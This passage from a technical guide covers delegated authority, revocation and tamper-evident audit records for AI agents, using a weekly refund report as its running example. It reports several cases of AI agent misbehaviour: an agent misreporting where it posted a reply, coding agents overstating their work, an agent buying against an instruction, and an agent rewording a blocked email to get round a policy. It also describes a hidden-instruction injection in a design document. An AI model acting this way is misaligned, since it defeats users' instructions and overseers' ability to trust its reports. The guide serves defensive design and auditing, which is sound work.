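*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds a claim called `agentic_ctx` for handovers between agents. `sub` and `act` stay fixed for the whole transaction, while the token service updates `agentic_ctx` each time another agent takes over. In Ana's run, the fields would change as follows.

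| Field | Finance agent's token | Reader agent's token | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub` | Ana | Ana | Fixed |
| `act` | Finance agent | Finance agent | Fixed |
| `scope` | Read North, East and West | Read West | May only narrow |
| `current_actor`, in `agentic_ctx` | Finance agent | Reader agent | Replaced at each handover |
| `originator`, in `agentic_ctx` | Finance agent | Finance agent | Fixed |
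| `hop_count`, in `agentic_ctx` | 1 | 2 | Rises by one |

Keeping `act` fixed prevents what Raut calls identity laundering, in which a low-trust outside agent sends its request through a trusted internal one. In the draft's example, an outside assistant starts a request for a user and an internal billing agent completes it, but the final token still identifies the assistant. The token can also record the lowest assurance level of any agent in the chain, and a more trusted agent cannot raise that level later.

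However, the outer `act` identifies the current actor in token exchange, while in Raut's draft it identifies the agent that obtained the original access token. A ledger system built for token exchange would therefore check the finance agent's rights when the reader agent was making the request. Before using both formats, a company should make sure that the ledger system reads `current_actor` in transaction tokens.

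The token service also uses `hop_count` to stop agents from calling each other in an endless loop. The count is reliable only if every agent requests a new token before calling the next service, because an agent that forwards its old token leaves the count too low. Tulshibagwale and colleagues warn that replacing transaction tokens can defeat the tokens' main purpose, so companies should replace them only for handovers between agents.

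The OAuth working group has adopted the base draft, but Raut's extension is an individual proposal. Its May version expired on 23 November 2026, so builders should check the IETF's page for a newer one.

### Six kinds of delegation

Tokens record what the authorization server decided when it issued them. *Overlaying Governance* instead keeps delegations in a live graph that an authorization engine consults at each request. The paper distinguishes six kinds of delegation, which a designer can combine.

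| Kind | What limits it | How Ana might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | The agent could do everything she can, including approve refunds |
| Scoped | Certain actions or resources | Read three ledgers |
| Conditional | A condition that must hold at the time | Only from the company network |
| Depth-bounded | The number of further handovers | The finance agent may delegate once, and the reader agent may not |
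| Temporal | A start or end time | Until 31 December |
| Group | Approval by several people | Ana and West's own controller must both agree |

Ana's Monday comparison needs a delegation that is limited in scope and time and allows one further handover. According to the paper, full delegation corresponds to impersonation and is a poor choice for agents.

The engine lets an agent open a document only if the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the document belongs to, and a chain of valid delegations leads back to a person who may open the document. In one example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which gives one agent the right to read documents and another the right to change code. A hidden instruction in a design document tells the reading agent to push the code to production. Even if the agent tries to comply, it can't push the code because it has no access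 to it.

*Overlaying Governance* proves that every permitted agent request has such a chain behind it, and that access ends when no such chain remains. But the chain can start with any suitable person, so if another controller had also delegated to the reader agent, the agent might keep its access to West after Ana cancelled her delegation. For a run under Ana's authority, the engine should require a chain that starts with u-7c41.

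The evaluation measured speed on 13 synthetic scenarios modelled on Google Drive and Slack, the largest with about 786,000 stored relations. Adding the agent rules made the median check up to 32% slower, but it still took less than 7 milliseconds. The mean check took up to 2.2 times as long, because a minority of checks in the larger scenarios were much slower. Median times for adding a delegation ranged from 4.5 to 9.4 milliseconds. Live checks therefore seem fast enough to be practical, at least for short chains, since the simulated ones went no more than two steps beyond the first agent. The tests did not examine whether people choose sensible limits.

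### Credentials that a holder can only narrow

With token exchange, every handover needs a request to the authorization server. A capability credential avoids this because its holder can make a narrower copy without contacting anyone. One kind, the macaroon, lets a holder add restrictions but not remove them. In an example from *CAPMAS* (2026), an orchestrator agent restricts a macaroon to the "Projects" data and gives it to a manager agent. The manager adds a read-only restriction and passes it to a database agent, which can then only read project data.

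*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a similar credential for OAuth that lists the tools an agent may use and the values it may pass to them. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) states that in such designs, a token at step N must carry no more authority than the one at step N−1, and any enforcement point must be able to check this without calling a server.

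That independence makes revocation harder, because a signature cannot show that Ana cancelled her grant a minute ago. *AgentCap* (2026) therefore checks every link from the last agent back to the root for a valid signature, a properly narrowed scope and any revocation. It never relies on an earlier check of the chain. For the ledgers, this means the company still needs a current list of cancelled grants.

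Narrowing each agent's credential also does not protect a limit that several agents share. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent allowed to make one purchase that delegates to two purchasing agents, each allowed to buy one item. Together they can buy two items without either exceeding its own limit. A shared record has to reserve the purchase for one agent before either can pay.

Sources also disagree on whether a principal should be able to forbid further delegation. *AgentCap*, Niyikiza and *Overlaying Governance* all allow a limit on the length of the chain. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues call such limits an "anti-pattern" in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry group. An agent that cannot delegate may share its credential with another agent or relay that agent's requests as its own, and the log then shows the wrong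 actor. Tying credentials to a key that the model never sees makes sharing harder but does not prevent relaying. A limit is still useful against loops, as long as it allows the handovers that the task needs.

### Scheduled and queued runs

No user is logged in when the Monday comparison starts at 6 a.m. In Raut's procedure for scheduled work, the agent logs in with its own credentials, so the token usually has the agent in `sub` and no `act`. This is correct for a job that belongs to no particular person, but in Ana's task it leaves the principal out of the token before any sub-agent is involved.

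Tulshibagwale and colleagues let an internal service, such as the scheduler, request a transaction token for a particular user. The service can name that user in a statement it signs itself, or even in unsigned data. The token service must authenticate the scheduler and decide whether it may make such a request. The token service should also look up Ana's grant for t-58 for the comparison. Otherwise, a faulty scheduler could start runs under anyone's authority.

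Queues create the same problem. Drupal, a system for running websites, normally checks permissions against the person who is logged in. When an AI task waits in a queue, the software can lose track of that person, and timed jobs run as an anonymous visitor. Drupal's *Propagate and enforce an explicit executor* sets out a plan to fix this:

1. A trusted part of the system determines which real account the work should run as, and ignores any identity that the caller supplies.
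2. The queue carries a reference to that account along with the work.
3. When the work starts, a shared service loads the account and stops before using any tool if the account is missing or blocked.
4. The service switches to the account, does the work and switches back, even after an error.

Drupal's plan assigns scheduled work to a service account but requires delegated work to run as the person who delegated it. Ana's comparison is both scheduled and delegated. It should run as Ana, because the plan reserves service accounts for work that belongs to no person and prohibits using them to get around someone's missing access. The plan does not cover how to show that an agent did the work. Drupal would record Ana as the author, so a company would need a separate record of the agent to avoid impersonation.

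For the refund comparison, the queue should hold identifiers for Ana, her grant, the task and the run, but no access token. A token might expire in the queue, and anyone who could read the queue could copy it. When the run reaches the front, the dispatching software checks that Ana's account is active and her grant is current, recalculates the effective authority and requests a new token.

It should do the same when a paused session resumes. Suppose the agent reads East on Friday and then waits for an approval, and Ana loses access to East over the weekend. When the agent continues on Monday, a new token will prevent further reads, but Friday's figures will still be in the model's context. The safest response is to discard that context and start a new run.

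### Valid requests whose reason has lapsed

A run can pass every one of these checks after its purpose has ended. Bucci, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, another DIF draft, describes this as "the valid request made for an invalid reason". Suppose Ana authorised the comparison for a pricing review that finished in October, but the job still runs every Monday in December. Her account is active, she may still read all three ledgers and the token is new, but no one needs the report. Bucci calls this ghost execution.

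This happens because a credential and the work it serves have separate lifetimes. Renewing a token overnight keeps the credential valid but does not establish that anyone still wants the work. Bucci finds no widely adopted standard that specifies when a piece of work should end regardless of its credentials. Dick Hardt's draft protocol, AAuth, gives the work its own record, called a mission, but according to Bucci the protocol does not yet support narrowing authority at each handover.

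A company can do much of this without a new standard. Ana's grant can state its purpose, an end date and the event that ends it, such as the close of the pricing review. The dispatching software can check the task's status before each run and ask Ana to renew the grant every quarter. If she does not answer, the task stops. Bucci likewise recommends that a system refuse to act when it cannot confirm current authority, with explicit exceptions for cases such as emergency access, where stopping could do more harm.

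Bucci also wants systems to check whether the person behind a grant can still direct the work. The draft distinguishes five states: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated. An agent could continue through a short absence, but if the person stopped responding, authority would pass to someone named in advance. This check matters most for an agent that manages an elderly person's money or care. It is also the least settled part of the proposal, because somebody has to decide which state the person is in, and a wrong decision could take away that person's control. For Ana's ledgers, her employment record and a named deputy are probably enough.

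### When the principal changes role or leaves

The identifier u-7c41 still refers to Ana after all of these changes, so the system has to look up her current rights and position separately.

| Change | What the next run should do |
|---|---|
| Ana goes on holiday | Continue until the grant's end date, unless a step needs her approval |
| Ana gains a thirteenth ledger | Read the same three as before, because her grant has not changed |
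| Ana loses access to West | Stop and tell her, because two ledgers no longer make the comparison she authorised |
| Ana moves to a subsidiary | Stop until someone confirms that her new role allows her to lend this access |
| Ana leaves the company | Stop until another person with the necessary rights makes a new grant |

When Ana leaves, the company could keep Ben's report arriving by switching the job to the agent service's own account. This would change the principal without anyone agreeing to it, even though the run could read the same three ledgers. If the company wants the organisation to be the principal from then on, an administrator should approve that as a new grant.

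Her successor should not automatically inherit the old grant either, because the new controller may have different ledgers and has not agreed to share anything with Ben.

### How long access lasts after issuance stops

Stopping new tokens does not cancel existing ones. In Carleton's draft, a platform retires an agent by no longer signing assertions, the statements that the agent exchanges for access tokens. The agent can then keep its access for at most:

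remaining assertion lifetime + access-token lifetime

Suppose an assertion lasts 5 minutes and an access token lasts 10:

- At 09:00 the platform signs an assertion and immediately afterwards retires the agent.
- Just before 09:05 the agent exchanges the assertion for an access token.
- Just before 09:15 the access token expires.

The agent has kept its access for almost 15 minutes after the platform retired it, and 15 minutes (5 + 10) is the maximum. If the assertion had only 2 minutes left at retirement, the maximum would be 12 minutes. Carleton's draft covers agents that act for themselves, but the arithmetic is the same when Ana cancels her grant.

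The calculation assumes that the agent cannot exchange its access token for anything that lasts longer. Transaction tokens can break that assumption, because a token service may issue one that outlasts the access token exchanged for it. If the agent obtained a 5-minute transaction token just before 09:15 and replaced it once just before it expired, access would last until almost 09:25. Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend limiting the number of these replacements. A company can also require every transaction token to expire no later than its access token, which keeps the maximum at 15 minutes.

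The gap can be much longer with an outside supplier. If a five-minute grant yields an access token that lasts a day, as in the ID-JAG example, access could continue for 24 hours and 5 minutes.

### Revocation signals

A fifteen-minute gap may be acceptable for a weekly report but not for an agent that pays refunds. The ledger system closes most of the gap by checking Ana's grant at every request. Where that check is too slow, the system that records a cancellation can notify the others. Bucci identifies two existing standards that could carry these notices, the Shared Signals Framework and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), but neither has an agreed source for notice that a piece of work has ended.

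Carleton's draft has a similar gap, since no signal yet tells an authorization server that an agent has retired for good.

The signal should stop every agent that relies on the cancelled authority and leave the others running. When Ana cancels her grant, both the finance agent and the reader agent should stop. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) proposes such cascading revocation in real time. If only the reader agent is at fault, the company should be able to cancel its delegation and let the finance agent continue, so Bucci and colleagues make each delegation separately revocable. They also recommend giving every delegation an expiry date, so that systems do not have to keep records of cancelled ones forever.

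A company may also want to restrict an agent before it is sure anything is wrong. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes the authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use. If a security alert concerned the finance agent, the company could reduce the reader agent's usable authority to nothing while investigating, without cancelling either grant.

No signal is instantaneous, so if Ana cancels her grant in the same second as the agent asks for West, either message may arrive first. According to Zhou and Zhang, the effect of revocation also depends on how far the work has progressed. Revocation can block the next read, but figures the run has already stored need separate controls. The last chance to stop the report is just before delivery, so the dispatching software should check Ana's grant again then, when the delivery service checks Ben's rights.

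### When a new beneficiary needs a new grant

Changing the beneficiary does not change the run's access to the ledgers, so checks on read access will not detect it. But Ana agreed to lend her access for a report to Ben. She has to agree again only if the report would go to someone she has not accepted.

| Change | New grant? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ben gets a new email address | No | He is still u-20e8 |
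| Ben loses access to some of North's rows | No | The delivery check removes those rows |
| Carla replaces Ben as sales lead | Yes | Ana named Ben, not whoever holds his job |
| Ben wants Carla to receive a copy | Yes | Ben cannot extend Ana's permission |
| Carla joins a group that Ana chose as the recipient | No | Ana accepted changes in membership, but the system still has to check what Carla may see |

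Naming a group saves Ana from renewing the grant after every staff change, but it lets whoever manages the group decide who receives the report. For sensitive ledgers, naming each person is safer.

If the recipient changes from Ben to Carla during a run, the dispatching software has to cancel the delivery to Ben, get a new grant from Ana and start another run for Carla, rather than edit the recipient in place. Tulshibagwale and colleagues define a claim, `tctx`, for details that must stay the same throughout a transaction. If the company records Ben there, no later service can substitute Carla.

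## Recording the run so that it can be audited

Suppose an auditor asks next June why Ben has a figure from the West ledger. By then the tokens from run r-4107 will have expired, the model's context will be gone, and Ana may have a different job, so the auditor will have only the records. They need to show who authorised the run, which agent acted, who received the result, and whether each action was within the grant.

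### The minimum fields and the missing beneficiary

The AIMS draft by Kasselman and colleagues requires tamper-evident logs, in which later changes leave a trace. At a minimum, audit events must record:

- the authenticated agent's identifier;
- the delegated subject, meaning the user or system the agent acts for, if there is one;
- the resource or tool;
- the action requested and the decision;
- the time and an identifier that links related events;
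- any risk assessment that influenced the decision;
- any later restriction or withdrawal of access, and its cause.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that this list covers the action but not its arguments, such as the recipient. A log that meets the minimum could show that the agent sent a report but not who the recipient was.

Cloudflare's Agent Activity Log, which Silverlock describes as part of the Agent Access Model, adds fields for the run and its task template, the component that enforced the decision, the exact scope of the request, the destination and the outcome. It also distinguishes reading data from creating, updating or deleting it, and includes refusals.

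The record needs two fields: the beneficiary in Ana's grant and the recipient that the delivery service observed. A destination alone doesn't identify the beneficiary. In Ana's run it might be a folder path, and the folder may be shared or have a new owner by the time of the audit. A destination also shows only where the report went, not where it should have gone. With a single field, if something replaced Ben with Carla before the system wrote the entry, the log would contain Carla and look normal.

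Other drafts have the same gap. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives a sample action record with the fields `actor` and `on_behalf_of`, but none for a recipient. A developer might put Ben in `on_behalf_of` because the report is for him, which would wrongly record him as the source of authority. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (2026), another draft on the IETF's site, records the decision maker, the tool or resource, the policy result and the time, none of which identifies Ben.

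Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant log entries contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the system complied, however many events it records. For example, if the company's rule is "send the report only to the beneficiary in the grant", an auditor cannot check compliance from a log that omits that beneficiary.

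### A complete record and a faulty one

The complete record for r-4107 combines entries from four systems, linked by the run's identifier. The last column shows what the record would contain if every agent used one service account, svc-agents, and no system passed on the run's details.

| Field | Complete record | Who writes it | Faulty log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and run | t-58, template version 4; r-4107, attempt 2 | Dispatching software | Missing |
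| Requester | Ana, u-7c41 | Dispatching software | Missing |
| Principal | Ana, u-7c41 at company-login | Authorization server | Missing |
| Grant | g-212, approved by Ana on 5 October, valid until 31 December | Authorization server | Missing |
| Beneficiary in the grant | Ben, u-20e8 at company-login | Authorization server | Missing |
| Actor | Finance agent, a-93bd | Ledger system, from the token | svc-agents |
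| Model version | The version running at dispatch | Dispatching software | Missing |
| Action and arguments | Read refunds for 23–29 November in North, East and West | Ledger system | Three reads of "refunds" |
| Decision | Allowed under policy version 17, token tok-0197 | Ledger system | Allowed |
| Actual recipient | u-20e8, at 09:04 on 30 November | Delivery service | "Report sent" |
| Content | Fingerprint of Ben's version, with North's 40 rows and West's average | Delivery service | Missing |

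The full record also needs entries for the other two attempts. Without them, the auditor could not tell why the agent read North and East twice, or whether Ben's click on "retry" gave him a second report.

Nian and colleagues give an example where such entries matter more. An agent tries to send an email, but a policy check blocks it. The agent then changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell an ordinary message from a retry that got around the policy.

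### Working through the four questions

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* recommends that, before opening any log, the auditor and the company agree on the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and their writers, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The evidence can then support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable. For run r-4107, the claim is that every action was within grant g-212 and that the system delivered the result only to Ben.

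To find who authorised the run, the auditor looks up g-212 in the authorization server's log and finds that Ana approved it before the run began. The auditor must also check that she could read all three ledgers at 09:00 on 30 November. Her access rights next June don't show this, because they may have changed by then. In the faulty log, svc-agents could have been working for anyone allowed to use the platform, so the auditor cannot tell who authorised the run and would be wrong to conclude that nobody did.

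The ledger system's entries show which agent acted because they include the finance agent's identifier. In the faulty log, the reads could have come from any agent on the platform or from an employee who had the account's password.

The delivery service's entry shows that the report went to u-20e8, the beneficiary in the grant. It does not show whether Ben opened the report or forwarded it to Carla. The faulty log's entry, "Report sent," does not even show that the recipient was inside the company.

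Finally, the auditor compares each action and its arguments with the grant, which covers reading refunds in the three ledgers. The auditor uses the fingerprint to confirm that a stored copy of the report is the version Ben received, then checks that the copy contains only what he was allowed to have. The faulty log records three reads of "refunds" but not which ledgers were read, so one of them could have been South.

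A wider claim, such as "every Monday report went only to Ben", is easier to disprove than to support. One delivery to Carla would disprove it, as long as the grant log is complete and contains no grant for her. Supporting it requires evidence that the records include every delivery.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* illustrates the difference with a firm that says a person approves every external email. For one email, the chat window recorded a user's confirmation, but the authorization server's complete log held no matching grant, which contradicts the claim. For another, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost in a storage migration. The claim is undecidable for that email because the grant may have existed. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure.

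### Why enforcement points should write the record

Models' accounts of their own work are often wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al.) describes an agent that said it would reply "silently via email only" while it posted the reply in a public Discord channel. A log based on that statement would have listed the wrong recipients.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the unfaithful claims it studied (69.3%) overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong copy of the project and reported "Done", so the person who needed the changes did not get them. Reports can also mislead by omission. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared an observer's answers to the same questions about 37 tasks when it had the full execution record and when it had only the user's instructions and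 the agent's reports. Without the full record, the observer could recover 40.7 percentage points less.

The harness is a better source than the model, but its record also needs checking. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness wrote the record. Readers could identify what went wrong in up to nine runs in ten from such records, but when the researchers altered a record, even the best reader noticed only half of the changes. A second log of the traffic between harness and model made it possible to find what the harness's record had left out or added.

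The ledger system can be the second writer for the ledgers. Kühlewind and Birkholz want services to record each request as it arrives, whatever the agent reports about it. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the receiving service sign a receipt for each action and that the agent's owner be able to decrypt the receipt. Neither method helps if the service refuses to make a record, a limit Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge.

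*Bounded Agents* (2026) has the infrastructure store the action, principal, scope, policy version and decision before an action can run, so every action that passes through it has an entry. An entry written beforehand cannot show whether the action succeeded, so the ledger system still has to add the outcome. The delay can be small; Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action before it ran and keeping a tamper-evident record.

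The model's account is still a useful supplement. It might explain why the agent tried West again or which document led it to ask for South. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging reasoning traces, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. Silverlock, more cautiously, says useful logging does not require keeping every prompt and all the model's reasoning. For Ana's run, the company could keep the reasoning for a short time in a separate file, labelled as the model's own account, but none of the four answers should depend on it.

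### What a signed receipt proves

*A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each action. Each receipt contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so removing one from the middle leaves a visible break, although removing the latest ones does not. A valid receipt establishes that the holder of a particular key issued the record and that nobody has changed it since. Toraman states that it does not establish that a named person approved the action beforehand, that the agent was right or that the intended effect occurred.

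Suppose a software fault makes the gateway treat South as part of Ana's grant. The gateway allows the read and signs a genuine receipt with the verdict "allow", even though Ana never lent her access to South. The receipt for Ben's report would also be genuine if the agent had counted East's refunds twice.

Signing cannot restore a missing entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites a test from an earlier version of *Hearsay* in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into records. Linking the harness's own entries by fingerprint exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

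*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes that the user sign an approval before the agent starts. The signed statement contains the scope, the time window, a fingerprint of the operator's instructions and a commitment to the state of the model, and it is stored in an append-only log. This would let an auditor verify Ana's consent without relying on the company that runs the agent. The auditor would still have to compare each action with the scope she signed.

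Receipts for handovers have a similar limit. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) has each issuer sign a receipt when it adds an agent to a delegation chain. If the finance agent hands work to the reader agent, the receipts can show that trusted issuers vouched for both. They do not show which ledgers either agent's token covered at the time, so the auditor also needs the authorization server's entries.

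### A purchase with three accurate records

Records are harder to link when they belong to different companies. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, Fortune, August 2026) describes a person who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, and the person disputes the charge.

The retailer's records show an order through the person's account. The agent provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the instruction. The agent may have used a token that permits purchases, which the person approved weeks earlier. The agent provider never shared the limit on this task, so the retailer could not check it.

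Luitel proposes a task reference that accompanies every request and appears in each company's records. The reference alone does not authorize anything. The agent provider links it to the user, the agent and the approved limits in a signed authorization record. The retailer checks this record before completing the sale. If the limits included "no purchase", the retailer would refuse the order and the user would get a receipt explaining why.

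Google's Agent Payments Protocol already records the limits a user approved and what each participant saw, but according to Luitel, it does not specify how long each company must keep the evidence. A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

The refund comparison would have the same gap if an outside supplier hosted West's ledger and logged only a customer account. Ana's company should therefore agree with the supplier on a reference for each run, which both will store.

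### Negative tests

The company can test its checks and its records together by attempting actions that should fail. The tester should first complete a normal run, because a system that refused everything would pass all of these tests.

| Test | What the tester does | Expected result | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped beneficiary | Changes the recipient from Ben to Carla after the authorization server has issued the delivery token | The delivery service refuses, and Carla receives nothing | Ben as the authorised beneficiary, Carla as the requested recipient |
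| Expired grant | Lets Ana's grant expire during the run while the access token is still valid | The ledger system refuses the next read | The grant's end time and the later time of the refused read |
| Token from another run | Starts a second run of t-58 and uses its valid token and key for a request in r-4107 | The ledger system refuses the request | Both run identifiers |
| Principal named only in the prompt | Starts a task that has no grant, with "Ana (u-7c41) authorises this" in the prompt | The authorization server issues no token for Ana | No principal, and a refusal for lack of a grant |

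The second test can expose a system that checks the token but never looks up the grant. The third test requires a current token and a matching key. If the tester used last week's token, the ledger system might refuse only because the token had expired, and the tester would learn nothing about the run check.

The test fails if the agent correctly refuses a request but doesn't log the refusal. The tester can also delete one delivery entry from a copy of the agent's log and confirm that comparing the copy with the delivery service's log reveals the missing entry.

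### The privacy cost of recording who authorised what

If every request contains Ana's identity, the company can trace each one to her, but the log also becomes a detailed history of her work. SpruceID, which sells digital identity systems to governments, argues in *When an AI Agent Acts on Behalf of a Resident* that including a resident's identity in every request would link that person's dealings with benefits, licensing and records offices into one profile. It recommends selective disclosure, in which the agent proves only what the receiving office needs to know, for example that a resident with a verified identity authorised it to submit an application.

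The ledger system needs Ana's identifier to look up her rights, but an outside charting service could work with only a reference to the run.

The log can also leak what the ledgers protect. Surapani and colleagues note that a complete log may contain the task, the model's reasoning, personal data and the claims in tokens, which makes it a valuable target. If it contained West's rows, anyone able to read the log could read West. The drafts offer several ways to reduce the exposure:

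- Kasselman and colleagues advise logging a token's identifier or hash, never the full token.
- Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest a different identifier for each outside service where the services do not need to link their records.
- They would also store the output of tools as a hash, or encrypt it so that only a particular auditor can read it.
- Where work crosses to another organisation, an opaque identifier can replace the list of people and agents that took part.
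- Luitel would keep the task reference short-lived and visible only to the companies involved in the task.

These measures make an audit harder. An auditor needs the company's protected table to link Ana's separate identifiers. A hash can confirm that a stored report is the one Ben received, but nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash, so the company should keep the report itself for as long as an auditor may need it, with its own access rules and a deletion date.

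### Attribution and legal responsibility

The complete record shows who or what did each part of the run. Ana authorised the run, the finance agent read the ledgers, and the delivery service put the report in Ben's folder. If the report causes harm, the record does not settle who is legally responsible.

Suppose an administrator's mistake in the release rules put East's single refund of 4,200 euros in Ben's report, and the customer complains. The log can show which version of the rules applied and who had changed them. Whether the company owes the customer anything depends on the law and its contracts, and a log entry doesn't make Ana or the agent liable.

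Kühlewind and Birkholz give an example with more parties. A user asks for a cheap flight, and the user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user receives a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Linked records could show where the request changed, which would help the user decide whom to ask for a refund, but they would not establish that the user was entitled to one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* also separates its verdicts from liability. It adds that neither a confirmation nor a grant shows what the person understood.

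Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use. If an agent can spend money or release data through other companies, the contracts with them should specify who bears a loss and how long each company must keep its records.
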